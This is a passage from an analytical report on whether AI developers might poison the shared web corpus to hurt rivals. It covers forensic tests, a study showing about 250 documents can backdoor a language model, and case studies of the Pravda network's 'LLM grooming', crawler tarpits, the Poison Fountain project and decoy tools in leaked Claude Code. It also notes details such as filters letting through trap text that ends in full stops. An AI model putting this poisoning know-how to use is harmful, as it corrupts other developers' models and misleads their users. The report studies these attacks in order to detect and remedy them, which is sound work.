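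Some publishers have reasons other than harming rivals for giving crawlers unusual content. A site may send crawlers a plain version of its pages to save bandwidth. A shop may write pages for chatbots in the hope that they will recommend its products, so it wants models to learn from the text and has no wish to damage them. A site owner who objects to AI training may deliberately feed crawlers nonsense, but this usually has nothing to do with competition between developers. Public access to the pages doesn't rule out sabotage, since a saboteur can leave them visible with no extra effort.

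#### Whether the suspect avoids its own text

A saboteur would want to keep the bad pages out of its own training data. Outsiders can't inspect that data, and the summaries that the EU requires are too coarse to show whether it contains particular pages. But outsiders can test the models. If the pages contain distinctive mistakes, such as an invented command in a programming language, an investigator can check which developers' models repeat them. It would be suspicious if every rival's model repeated the invented command and the suspect's didn't.

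A suspected developer's own model may avoid the mistake for innocent reasons. The developer may have removed its chatbot's output as a sensible precaution, because that output can be poor training material, or it may have used an older crawl. Even a model that trained on the pages may not repeat the mistake. Myakala and colleagues' small model remembered nearly all of the invented facts it was trained on, but a large model might see an invented command only a few times among billions of documents and never learn it.

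How the suspect removed the pages from its own training data is stronger evidence than the removal itself. A general filter would also remove similar pages from other sources and miss some of the suspect's own. If only the suspicious pages are missing and the filter would have let them through, the suspect probably had a list of them. It could still have got the list innocently, for example from a security company that had already reported the pages.

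#### Harm from a few documents

If ordinary pollution caused the harm, its severity should depend on how much of the corpus is synthetic, and removing a few hundred pages from billions should make no noticeable difference. A joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that deliberate poisoning can work quite differently.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The larger models had larger corpora, ranging from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The number of poisoned documents needed for the attack to work stayed nearly constant, at about 250, whereas earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control some percentage of the corpus. The attack therefore still worked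 on the largest corpus, where the poisoned share was about one forty-third of that in the smallest. The researchers found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a model to particular tasks.

However, the documents only gave the model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase sets off. In this case, the model wrote gibberish. The result doesn't show that 250 documents can make a model worse at everything. Nolan (2025), in *A small amount of bad data can 'poison' even the largest AI*, overstates the study's scope by saying that it covered the largest models on the market, because 13 billion parameters is small by the standards of today's leading models.

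Based on the study, an investigator may be able to tell the two kinds of harm apart by training one model on the corpus without the suspicious pages and another without the same number of randomly chosen pages. If the fault disappears only in the first model, a few documents caused it. This would be very expensive with a full-sized model, but the number of documents needed hardly depended on model size, so a small model might be enough for faults of this kind.

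A few documents can also cause a fault by accident. When a subject is new or obscure, a few honest mistakes may outnumber the correct pages. A broken website template could print the same garbled text after the same heading on hundreds of pages, which might resemble a backdoor. Even a real backdoor might not come from a competitor, since criminals and pranksters could also plant one.

The test can also miss real poisoning. Ordinary quality checks won't reveal a backdoor unless they include the phrase that triggers it. Vasilios Mavroudis, one of the study's researchers, told Nolan that it is fairly easy to notice when a model stops responding, but harder to detect when it has only become less helpful. He also described preliminary evidence that further training on clean data weakens the effects of poisoning. A finished model may therefore behave normally even though the poisoned pages are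 still in the corpus and could affect the next model trained on it.

### Tracing the text to a developer

If an investigator has a set of pages that somebody seems to have planted, a watermark can help identify the company whose model wrote them, provided that company uses watermarks. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (Susser, Thickstun and Vidan, 2026) explains that a watermark detector looks for a known statistical pattern, so its false alarms are easier to limit than those of a detector that relies on style. The watermark detector reports a p-value, the probability of seeing a pattern at least that strong by chance in text without the watermark.

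A small p-value is less impressive after a long search. If an investigator tests five million pages and accepts any with a p-value below one in 10,000, about 500 pages without the watermark will pass. It works better to pick the suspicious pages first and test them as a group. Suppose 200 out of 1,000 pages have a p-value below 5%, when chance would produce about 50. Some of the 1,000 almost certainly carry the watermark, even if nobody can say which. (The same pooling could measure the total amount of watermarked text on the web.)

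Watermarks are incomplete evidence of who produced a text. Watermarking requires the cooperation of the company that runs the model, so text from a model on someone's own computer may carry no mark. Susser and colleagues note that watermarks are usually weaker in computer code than in stories, because code leaves fewer choices about what to write next. A saboteur might choose a narrow subject such as a programming language, where this weakness would matter. A user can also try to remove the mark by editing the text. A developer that wanted to hide its role could switch off its own watermark or write the pages with a rival's chatbot, which would leave the rival's mark on them.

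Without a watermark, an investigator can compare the wording with known samples from several models. Models seem to differ in style, since Dolezal and colleagues found that the detector Binoculars caught GPT-4o's text more easily than Claude's. But a program trained to choose among five models may pick one of them even when a sixth wrote the text. Before relying on such a program, the investigator needs to know how often it identifies the right developer and how often it wrongly identifies this particular suspect. An overall accuracy figure doesn't give the second rate, and both rates need to be measured on text as recent and as heavily edited as the suspicious pages.

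Even a perfect trace may be weak evidence of motive. Suppose the suspect's chatbot writes 40% of the synthetic text on the web, so about 40% of innocent batches of pages trace to it. If every saboteur used its own chatbot, the trace would be 2.5 times as common after sabotage by the suspect as in innocent cases. If only 40% of saboteurs were that careless, the trace would be equally common in both and would not help distinguish them. A trace to a model that the suspect has never released is much stronger evidence because no ordinary customer could have used it, though an outside tester or a thief might have.

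Investigators can also check whether a particular model trained on the text. The simplest sign is that the model repeats distinctive mistakes it couldn't have learned elsewhere. A watermark in the text might also leave a faint trace, since models learn the statistical patterns in their training data. Hidden traits, such as the fondness for owls that Cloud and colleagues studied, are less useful because they passed only between models with the same base, which rivals usually don't share. At best, these methods show that the text reached the victim's model, which helps establish the damage but not who caused it.

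None of this identifies the publisher. The text on the French roofer's page may have come from an OpenAI or Anthropic model, but the roofer put it on the web. To connect a developer with the publication, the investigator needs records of who registered and paid for the websites, or which account asked the chatbot for the text. Even a payment from someone at the company doesn't show that the company approved the publication, because an employee or contractor might have acted alone.

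### Messages, code and later conduct

Internal messages are the most direct evidence of intent. The useful ones connect a particular act with the harm, such as an instruction to publish certain pages so that a competitor's next model will fail. General talk of crushing the competition is much weaker evidence, because managers who only want to build a better product say such things too. A message may also be a joke or a proposal that someone later rejected. A lack of incriminating messages does not rule out sabotage, because the people involved may have been careful about what they wrote down.

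Salop mentions business reasons that a defendant or its lawyers invent to use in a lawsuit. So a company's explanation for the pages is more believable if it appears in a plan written before the pages went online than if the company first offers it after a complaint.

A company's code can show what it did even if nobody there will explain it. The strongest evidence would be that the suspect's training filter listed the planted pages before they appeared on the web. A program that sends bad text to rivals' crawlers but not to the suspect's own would be nearly as strong. But a company might do something similar to identify or mislead customers who are copying its model, and its engineers might publish test pages to see which crawlers visit. An outsider can therefore easily misread a single file without the discussion around it.

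A developer's response to a warning can also help distinguish a side effect from sabotage. Suppose a fix would keep one unit of the suspect's text out of everyone's corpus without reducing what the suspect earns from its product. In the five-developer model, the fix saves the suspect, if shielded, 0.2 and each of its four rivals 1. If the fix costs 0.3, a self-interested developer will refuse it, which makes the pollution a known side effect. If it costs 0.1, the developer would gain by adopting it, so a refusal needs some other explanation.

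Rivals can turn this into a better test by offering to pay. If they offer a total of 0.5 towards the fix that costs 0.3, a self-interested developer would gain 0.4 and accept. Each rival would gain 0.875 after paying its share, so a developer that cares only about its relative payoff would refuse. A company could also refuse for innocent reasons, since its lawyers may worry that accepting would look like an admission or that a deal among competitors would break competition law. A hostile company might also accept just to avoid suspicion.

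### Putting the clues together

Several weak clues can add up to a strong case, but only if they are independent of each other. Bayes' rule combines them by taking the odds of sabotage before any of the clues and multiplying by a likelihood ratio for each one, which is how often the clue appears when there was sabotage divided by how often it appears when there wasn't.

All the numbers in this example are invented. Imagine 10,000 cases in which someone suspects a rival of sabotage, and suppose the suspicion is right in 100 of them. The prior odds are then 1 to 99. The investigator finds three clues:

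- The bad pages cluster on one narrow subject, which happens in 60% of sabotage cases and 3% of the others, a ratio of 20.
- Only crawlers can see them, which happens in 50% and 10%, a ratio of 5.
- The suspect's own model doesn't repeat their mistakes, which happens in 80% and 20%, a ratio of 4.

If the clues are independent within each group of cases, the odds become 1 × 20 × 5 × 4 to 99, or 400 to 99, which is a probability of about 80%.

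Now suppose many of the innocent cases with a cluster have the same cause, which also produces the other two clues. For example, a software company has a chatbot write simplified copies of its manual for crawlers, and the chatbot makes mistakes. The pages cluster because they all come from one manual, and readers don't see them because readers get the original. If the company also trains models, it has no reason to train on the copies.

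The crawler-only pages might then appear in 40% instead of 10% of the innocent cases that already have a cluster. The suspect's model might avoid the mistakes in 80% instead of 20% of the innocent cases that remain. The table shows how many cases are left after each clue.

| Clues found so far | Sabotage cases | Other cases, clues independent | Probability of sabotage | Other cases, clues correlated | Probability of sabotage |
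|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 9,900 | 1% | 9,900 | 1% |
| Narrow subject | 60 | 297 | 17% | 297 | 17% |
| Also crawler-only | 30 | 30 | 50% | 119 | 20% |
| Also absent from the suspect's model | 24 | 6 | 80% | 95 | 20% |

With correlated clues, the probability of sabotage is only 20%. The second clue adds little, and the third adds nothing because it is as common in the remaining innocent cases as in the sabotage cases. If only the second clue overlapped with the first and the third were independent, the probability would be about 50%. Before multiplying, an investigator should look for a single innocent explanation for everything found so far, and ask how often each further clue would appear if that explanation were true.

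The starting odds matter just as much. If sabotage accounted for one case in 1,000 instead of one in 100, the three independent clues would raise the probability of sabotage to 29% instead of 80%. Nobody knows the real figure, so two careful people can reach quite different conclusions from the same evidence.

A search that finds nothing is also evidence. Suppose a thorough search would find an incriminating message in half of sabotage cases and an equally incriminating one in 1% of innocent cases. If the search finds nothing, the 80% probability of sabotage falls to 67%. If it finds a message, the probability rises to more than 99% with independent clues and to about 93% with the correlated ones. The message is such strong evidence because a badly made manual would explain all three earlier clues but wouldn't lead anyone to write the message.

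## How documented cases come out

Documented cases of people putting bad text in front of AI systems range from a journalist's joke to a Russian propaganda network. Most were deliberate, but none shows a developer spoiling the public web to hurt its rivals. One developer, Anthropic, did write code that could spoil the data of companies directly copying its product.

### The ordinary growth of synthetic pages

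Most of the synthetic text on the web is a side effect of people wanting a cheap way to make a web page. It sits mostly on small sites that few others link to. The French roofer would have published his page even if no company had ever trained a model on it, so he easily passes the no-economic-sense test.

The developers that supply the chatbots are in a different position because they almost certainly know about the problem. Researchers have warned about model collapse for years. The developers keep selling chatbots because customers pay for them, so the pollution is a side effect they know about but don't pay for. The verdict would change for a developer that had refused a precaution that would have saved it money, but outsiders don't have the records to check.

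This growth could include a deliberate campaign. The synthetic share rises by about eight percentage points a year, or some 160 million pages in a two-billion-page crawl. A saboteur who published 200,000 pages would account for one in 800 of them. Statistics about the whole web can't reveal or rule out a campaign of that size, so the verdict applies to the bulk of the text, not to every page.

### A false article about hot dogs

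In February 2026 the technology journalist Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing an article for his own website about which tech journalists are best at eating hot dogs. He ranked himself first, citing a championship that doesn't exist. Less than 24 hours later, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and the AI answers at the top of Google Search were repeating the claim, though Claude was not. In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, Schneier (2026) quotes Germain's account and comments that creating a website is all it takes to poison training data.

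This diagnosis is almost certainly wrong, because a new crawl and round of training would have taken much longer than a day. A chatbot with web search reads a few matching pages just before it answers, and the model itself doesn't change.

Germain also edited the article to say it was not satire, and for a while the chatbots seemed to take it more seriously. An edit can change answers that come from search, but not what a finished model has already learned.

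An investigator can check for this mistake by asking the same question with web search switched off. If the false answer disappears, it came from search, and the developer can fix it by blocking the page. If it persists, the model may have learned it in training.

### The Pravda network

The same confusion appears in a more serious case, the Pravda network. This group of 150 to 190 websites (counts vary) republishes pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a technical report on a language model, the network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, found that the network writes nothing original and collects its material from Russian state media and influencers.

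#### Who the articles are for

The American Sunlight Project, a research group, coined the term "LLM grooming" for publishing false stories in bulk so that chatbots will repeat them. At first, its researchers wrote only of a "potential intent" to do this, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*. They suspected it mainly because the networks' sites were so awkward to use that they didn't seem meant for people.

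The German broadcaster NDR came to a similar conclusion after analysing hundreds of thousands of articles on the network's German site. But there are other reasons to publish millions of pages that nobody reads. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* reports that the network's founder, Yevgeny Shevchenko, began his career in web development and search-engine optimisation. Someone with that training might produce pages in bulk to climb the search rankings, and a contractor who charged by the article would also produce them in bulk.

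Evidence of intent is better for a different Russian operation. Lautman's *Russia Is Trying to Groom AI Into Repeating Its Lies* describes Bloomberg's reporting on leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under American, British and EU sanctions. The plans include imitation Wikipedias and reference websites for developers' crawlers to copy into training data. One operation aimed at Germany called for more than 200,000 pages and set monthly quotas for influencing AI systems. These are only plans, and Lautman's account is second-hand, but such documents could settle a dispute about purpose. No comparable document about the Pravda network has surfaced.

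#### What chatbots repeat

Estimates of the effect on chatbots' answers vary widely. NewsGuard reported in March 2025 that leading chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims in 33% of their answers. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) tested four chatbots with 13 prompts, working from Manchester and Bern. According to figures quoted by UTS (2025), only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites. In NDR's test, chatbots cited the network in response to two of 30 queries.

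GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) found contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of the answers from Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large.

Much of the variation probably comes from differences in the questions. NewsGuard asked about false claims that the network had already spread. GDI, an organisation that studies disinformation, chose contested topics with little or no mainstream coverage, known as data voids. If the only pages about a Ukrainian village come from Kremlin-aligned sites, a chatbot that searches for the village will find only those pages. A 70% rate on such topics is compatible with a 5% rate on better-covered ones.

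Alyukov and colleagues conclude that chatbots' references to Kremlin disinformation reflect gaps in the available information rather than manipulation. Such gaps may explain why the chatbots used sites carrying the disinformation, but they don't rule out intent by the people who run those sites, because a propagandist can fill a gap on purpose. Lawfare distinguishes chatbots picking up a false story because it has spread widely from deliberate attempts to corrupt the chatbots. In both cases somebody planted the story deliberately, but only in the second did they intend it to reach chatbots.

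The largest measurement also points to search. For *LLM grooming, measured* (2026), Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies collected 18,263 answers about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election from four AI assistants. In Russian, 34.6% of answers cited sources that hostile states own or influence, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The rate didn't rise as the election approached, so the researchers attribute the differences mainly to how the assistants find their sources. Their count covers all hostile-state sources, not just the Pravda network.

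The American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* estimates that people in the EU receive at least 500,000 Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine a month. The figure is rough because its first step multiplies each country's population by the share of people who use chatbots for news and treats the result as a number of monthly visits, so someone who asks every day counts the same as someone who asks once. The estimate also covers exposure from any cause, so it can't show that the network has affected training.

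#### Whether models learned from it

The most direct evidence about training comes from *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit of Common Crawl by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab). In November 2024 the archive held 37 articles from the network's English-language site, and a year later it held about 40,000. Even if all 40,000 came from a single two-billion-page crawl, they would make up 0.002% of it, but their share of the pages on a narrow subject could be far higher.

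DFRLab then tested whether Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, had memorised propaganda. It gave the model the opening sentence of a known article and checked whether the model continued with the original text. The model's training data ends in December 2023, before most Pravda articles existed, so the test couldn't establish whether models memorise Pravda articles.

The results for older propaganda were mixed. Common Crawl had archived at least 17 copies of an article from the Russian state outlet RT about supposed biological laboratories in Ukraine, and the model reproduced the article almost word for word. Common Crawl had also archived nearly 10,000 pages from Reliable Russian News, part of a separate operation called Doppelgänger, but the model reproduced nothing from them. The number of archived pages is a poor guide to what a model learns. RT presumably wrote its article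 for human readers, so the model's reproduction of it doesn't show that anyone was targeting training data.

Luck also affects the outcome. Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms, built many of its sites so that the text appears only after a browser runs a script. Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run scripts, so it saved empty pages from those sites.

DFRLab says that training data has "already been compromised" and that the Pravda pages will "almost certainly skew" future answers. The RT result supports the first statement, at least for one model and one article. The second is a prediction that DFRLab couldn't test. Developers can remove the pages, as the developers of TildeOpen did when they excluded domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network. Removing them takes little work once somebody has published a list of the domains, so any harm should fall mostly on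 developers that don't look for the pages.

Whatever its effect, the network is a poor example of an attempt to make models worse. A propagandist needs chatbots to work well enough that people trust them. The Kremlin would benefit most from a model that is wrong about Ukraine but excellent at everything else. The network would be worth running even if no developer trained on its pages, because chatbots with web search would still find them.

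### Crawler traps

A crawler trap, or tarpit, feeds an unwelcome crawler endless generated pages to waste its time and bandwidth. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined two such tools, Nepenthes and Iocaine. To measure how much a trap burdens a crawler, they sent one into Iocaine and into an ordinary site with similarly sized pages and the same number of links per page. The crawler finished the ordinary site after 395 requests. In the trap, every request revealed more than four new addresses, and 5,053 remained unvisited when the researchers stopped at 1,500 requests.

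Some of this text reaches the shared corpus. From January to June 2026, Common Crawl stored 495 different pages from a Nepenthes maze, 55 from a trap that a blogger had built, and 4,353 from two sites belonging to Iocaine's developer. All of these sites belong to people who make the tools, so we can't tell from these figures how much comes from ordinary site owners who install them.

Filtering then removes most trap text. Zhang and colleagues reproduced the filters behind three public training corpora and found that between 0% and 6.7% of the text from Nepenthes and Iocaine survived. They also searched more than 443 million documents in FineWeb, one of those corpora, and found one page from the Nepenthes maze. It contained phrases such as "the Red Sox against the Dutch, was largely outside of the population".

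The filters seem to catch this text for superficial reasons. FineWeb's filters let through 69% of the archived pages from the blogger's trap. In the researchers' own version of that trap, 92% of pages got through when each paragraph ended in a full stop, but only 16% did without the full stops. Anyone who wanted trap text to reach a training corpus could make that much more likely by adding the full stops.

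A trap's purpose is easier to judge than its reach. It wastes the crawler's time even if the developer later discards the text, so it would be worth running even if every developer had perfect filters. Bad training data is at most a bonus, though some site owners would surely welcome it. The same reasoning probably applies to AI Labyrinth, a trap from the internet company Cloudflare, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test it, and their figures may not apply to it.

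### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain, by contrast, would be pointless if developers filtered out all its text. Website owners can send crawlers to the project's server, which generates a new piece of faulty text or code for each request. The Register, a technology news site, first reported on the project in January 2026. According to Futurism's summary of that report, its members see machine intelligence as a threat to the human species and "want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems".

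The Register's source, a single anonymous insider, said that the members work for major American AI companies. That raises the possibility that a developer's staff are attacking its competitors, but no public evidence supports it. The server accepts requests from anyone, so the members' own employers can pick up the poison as easily as other companies can. Suspecting a particular employer would call for evidence that it knew which sites to avoid before the project became public.

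#### The quality of the poison

Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 responses from the server and checked 322 by hand. In 68% of those, they found false facts, misused or invented programming functions, or broken logic. They could not identify anything wrong with the other 32% of the poison they checked.

The faulty code is hard to filter out. When the researchers ran it through the filters used for StarCoder2, a public programming model, 93.6% of it passed, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from the code-sharing site GitHub. StarCoder2 learned from code repositories, not from web crawls, so the result matters only if someone uploads the faulty code to a repository. A tool called Slopinator already automates the uploading.

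Between 0.1% and 50.8% of the text survived, depending on the filters. The filters rejected text mainly because it looked like technical documentation, and they rejected genuine documentation for the same reason.

#### How much of it spreads

Common Crawl captured Poison Fountain's own server only 14 times in the first half of 2026, among more than 12 billion pages. That is far below the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed for a backdoor. Those documents also all taught the same response to the same phrase. Poison Fountain's errors vary from one document to the next, so they should reinforce one another much less.

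The real spread could be wider, because site owners may send only the AI companies' crawlers to the server, and those companies don't publish what they collect. Zhang and colleagues found one independent site that used Poison Fountain, and Common Crawl had no record of it. They didn't train a model on Poison Fountain's output, so their study doesn't show whether it makes models worse.

*Discourse Poison Fountain*, a plugin for forum software, uses the project's poison more selectively. It adds hidden links to poisoned pages but by default uses robots.txt to tell crawlers not to visit them. Only a crawler that ignores the instruction should collect the poison, so a forum owner can reasonably call this self-defence. That argument doesn't work for the project's main server, which returns generated text even when a crawler requests robots.txt.

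Poison Fountain is best described as protest by data poisoning. It meets every test for deliberate harm, but it is neither sabotage nor spite as section 1 defines them. Its members expect to benefit, because they believe slowing AI down would make everyone safer, but that benefit doesn't come at the expense of a business rival.

### Decoy tools in Claude Code

At the end of March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming assistant, in a routine update. A programmer who blogs as alex000kim read the code and found a feature meant to hinder anyone who records Claude Code's traffic to train a competing model.

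When Claude Code sends a request to Anthropic's servers, the model receives it with definitions of the tools it may use, such as one for reading a file. The feature signals the server to add definitions of tools that don't exist. A company that trained its own model on recordings of these sessions could teach it to rely on the imaginary tools.

Four conditions have to hold before the program makes this request:

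- Anthropic has built the feature into that release.
- The customer is using the command-line version of Claude Code.
- The program is connecting to Anthropic directly and not through another provider.
- Anthropic has turned on a remote switch.

Public evidence doesn't establish that Anthropic ever turned the switch on. The leaked code runs on the customer's computer and contains only the request, so it doesn't show what the server did in response.

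Anthropic's statement in Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* attributes the leak to human error in packaging the release and doesn't mention the decoys. A spokesperson told Axios that dozens of capabilities in the code appeared finished but hadn't shipped. The article's examples don't include the decoys, so it's unclear whether the decoys were among those capabilities.

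#### What Anthropic had said about copying

The purpose is easier to establish than the use. Five weeks earlier, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) had announced that the company was developing safeguards to make Claude's output less useful for illicit distillation. Distillation means training one model on the output of a stronger one.

Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and over 16 million exchanges with Claude. By its count, MiniMax made nearly four-fifths of the exchanges, Moonshot AI most of the rest, and DeepSeek less than 1%. Anthropic said it had identified the companies from IP addresses, request metadata and signs in the infrastructure they used, and that in some cases industry partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

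The post doesn't include the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the attribution. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the story. Fortune (2026) treated the claims as allegations and asked where standard industry practice begins.

#### Defence or unfair competition

The defensive reading is fairly strong. If the accusations are true, the copiers used false accounts to take something that had cost Anthropic a great deal to develop, and they could avoid the decoys by not copying. Anthropic also said its safeguards should not make the product worse for legitimate customers.

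On the other hand, Anthropic itself calls distillation widely used and legitimate, and with hidden decoys it alone decides whose use is illegitimate. None of the four conditions checks whether the customer is copying anything, although Anthropic might have set the remote switch only for selected accounts. If it didn't, a researcher who recorded Claude Code sessions for an honest study could also collect false data. Alex000kim also points out that, ten days before the leak, Anthropic had used legal threats to make a rival programming tool, OpenCode, remove its built-in login for Claude subscribers. That dispute was about cheap access, not training data, but it is consistent with Anthropic wanting tight control over how others use its model.

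The code contains another countermeasure, which replaces some of the text the model writes between steps with a summary. At the time, it worked only for Anthropic's own staff. A summary gives a copier less to learn from without telling it anything false, so a company interested only in protection could have used summaries alone. That makes the decoys look a little more aggressive. But decoys also have a defensive use that summaries lack, because Anthropic would have good evidence of copying if a rival's model later tried to use one of the imaginary tools. There is no public sign that Anthropic used them this way.

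The decoys probably wouldn't have stopped a determined copier. Alex000kim estimates that such a copier could find a way round them after about an hour with the source code. The copiers in Anthropic's account also spread their requests over third-party cloud platforms, where the decoys don't work.

The decoys would be useless if nobody trained on Claude's output, so harming the copier's data is clearly a purpose. If Anthropic also expected to gain from that harm, the feature meets section 1's definition of strategic sabotage. This doesn't settle whether the measure was justified, which people who disagree about distillation will continue to dispute. The feature is not a case of polluting the shared corpus, because the decoys go to whoever made the request and could reach the public web only if somebody published the recorded sessions.

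### Looking for sabotage of the public corpus

A search of well-known controversies found no documented case of a developer degrading the public corpus to hurt its rivals. This is weak evidence that no case exists, because nobody has searched court records, regulators' files or the non-English press for this comparison.

The known cases are also a biased sample. Poison Fountain's makers advertise their work because they want others to join, and all three sites in Zhang and colleagues' main count of Common Crawl captures came from public posts on Reddit. A company attacking its rivals would keep quiet. If there had been five such campaigns, each with a 10% chance of exposure, the chance that all five would remain secret is 59%. If each had a 50% chance of exposure, it would be 3%.

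Technical difficulty wouldn't explain the lack of cases. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker can get text into training data through public discussion areas on other people's websites. Saboteurs therefore don't need their own website, and an investigator who finds poisoned text in a comment section shouldn't assume that the site's owner put it there.

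Poisoning a rival's training data can also be cheap. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research in which about $60 would have bought enough expired web addresses to poison 0.01% of either of two large image collections. The attack may still be a poor investment, since it also helps competitors it doesn't harm and risks a scandal if anyone reveals it.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Purpose | Target | Cost to the actor | Reach into the shared corpus | Verdict and confidence |
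|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth of synthetic pages | Cheap web content | None | Little or none; it usually saves money | Very large | Side effect; high confidence for the bulk of the text |
| Hot-dog article | To show how easily chatbots repeat a false claim | Chatbots with web search | 20 minutes | One page at most, apart from copies | A search effect, not a training effect; high confidence |
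| Pravda network | To spread pro-Kremlin claims | The public, probably including chatbot users | Running a large network; amount unknown | About 40,000 English-language articles in Common Crawl by November 2025 | Deliberate propaganda, not an attack on developers; high confidence. Moderate confidence that it targets chatbots, low confidence that it targets training in particular |
| Crawler traps | To deter crawlers and waste their time | Unwelcome crawlers | Probably small | Thousands of pages in Common Crawl; one found in FineWeb | Deliberate deterrence, with pollution mostly a by-product; fairly high confidence for Nepenthes and Iocaine, lower for AI Labyrinth |
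| Poison Fountain | To damage AI models in protest | AI developers in general | Volunteers' time and a server | 14 captures in Common Crawl in six months; spread through private crawlers unknown | Deliberate poisoning, with no sign of a commercial motive; high confidence about intent, low confidence that it has harmed any model |
| Decoy tools in Claude Code | To spoil data for copiers | Companies recording Claude Code traffic | Probably small | None unless someone publishes the sessions | Deliberate, with a plausible claim of self-defence; high confidence about purpose, no basis for saying that Anthropic used them |
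| A developer degrading the public web to hurt rivals | – | – | – | – | No documented case found; low confidence that none exists |

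## Remedies for a harm that nobody pays for

In the five-developer model, each unit of text a developer releases does a total of 4 in damage to the other developers, and the developer has no reason to take that damage into account. A Pigouvian tax, which is a charge equal to the harm an act does to others, would give it a reason. The tax would be (*n* − 1)*d*, or 4 per unit, and the developer would then release *a* − *d* − 4 = 5 units instead of 9. That volume maximises the developers' joint earnings.

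The developers would still object, because at 5 units each earns 12.5 before the charge and owes 20, leaving it with −7.5, compared with 4.5 under no charge. The government could return the money in equal shares, but each developer would then get back a fifth of its own payments, which weakens the charge. Raising the charge from 4 to 5 per unit corrects for this. Each developer then pays 25 and receives 25, but an extra unit still costs it 4 after the refund, so it stops at 5 units and keeps the full 12.5.

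### What a real charge would need

Section 3 described the choice between taxing the text that developers sell, much of which never reaches a crawler, and charging millions of websites for what they publish. A charge on published pages would also need a rule for whether a page counts as synthetic if a chatbot corrected two of its sentences, and processing the French roofer's form would probably cost more than the charge would collect from him.

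Developers would be easier to bill, but they don't know which answers their customers publish. When someone runs a downloadable model at home, there is no seller to tax, so a tax on large developers would lead people to produce some of the text with downloadable models instead, without making it any less harmful.

The harm is even harder to estimate because it differs from text to text. Suppose each developer releases two kinds of text, one harmless and one that costs every developer 2 per unit, so the average is still 1. Each kind brings the same benefit as the text in the original model. The right charges are 0 for the harmless text and 8 for the harmful text. A uniform charge of 4 cuts the harmless text from 10 units to 6, although 10 was best, and the harmful text from 8 to 4, although none would be best. This halves each developer's loss from 32 to 16, but 8 of the remaining 16 comes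 from discouraging the harmless text.

Officials would also have to set the charge without knowing whether *d* is above zero. Suppose it is equally likely to be 1 or 0. With no charge, each developer loses 8 if the damage is real and nothing if it isn't. A charge of 4 reverses those losses, and a charge of 2 means a loss of 2 either way. Doubt about the damage is therefore a reason for a smaller charge, provided it is cheap to collect. That doubt is also a reason to run the missing training experiment before taxing a whole industry.

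### Liability and bargaining

Liability would make polluters pay afterwards, through the courts. If every developer had to compensate the others in full, each unit would cost a developer 4, and it would stop at 5 units, as with the tax. It would pay 20 in compensation and receive 20 from the others. A court could also look at the particular text, so nobody would need to set an average charge for all text.

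But a claimant has to show which text caused the loss and who is responsible for it. That may be possible with a few hundred planted pages. It seems hopeless with incidental pollution, where the loss comes from hundreds of millions of pages that each contribute almost nothing. If only a tenth of the damage led to a successful claim, a developer would expect to pay 0.4 per unit and would release 8.6 units. Courts would have to award ten times the damage to bring that down to 5 units. Full compensation also leaves the harmed developer with no reason to filter, even when filtering is cheap.

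Bargaining requires no courts or taxes. According to the Coase theorem, people will negotiate an efficient deal if rights are clear and negotiation costs nothing. *Market Design for AI* identifies this theorem as the basis of the case for strong property rights. Five developers might reach a similar deal. If each agreed to release 5 units instead of 9, each would earn 12.5 instead of 4.5. They would have to monitor one another, because a developer that went back to 9 would earn 20.5 and reduce the others' earnings to 8.5 each. A competition authority might also object to rivals agreeing to limit their output.

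Developers cannot make a deal with publishers to keep synthetic pages off the web. A two-billion-page crawl gains about 160 million such pages a year, and spending one minute on each would keep about 1,300 people busy full-time for a single developer. Each developer would also prefer that a rival pay the publishers, since an unpublished page stays out of every developer's corpus. And once developers pay people not to publish, more people will threaten to.

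Buying good text is also difficult because it has so many rightsholders. In *The economics of copyright and AI*, a study for the European Parliament, Peukert (2025) considers it infeasible to make a separate deal with each of them at the scale of the internet.

### How a watermark works

If developers could reliably recognise synthetic text, they wouldn't need to limit it. Suppose all five marked their output, at a cost of 0.3 per unit, and everyone could then remove the marked text from their training data without cost or mistakes. Each would release 9.7 units and earn about 47, nearly four times what the best possible tax achieves. Real watermarks fall well short of this, but they deserve attention because the potential gain is so large.

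A language model writes one token at a time, and at many steps several tokens would do. In a design that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, a secret key and the preceding token determine how the vocabulary is split into favoured and unfavoured tokens at each step. The model is then made slightly more likely to choose a favoured token. Readers see nothing odd, but a detector with the key can repeat every split and count how many of the text's tokens were favoured.

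Suppose for simplicity that each token is a whole word and that half the vocabulary is favoured at each step. About half the words in ordinary text will then be favoured, compared with 60% in marked text.

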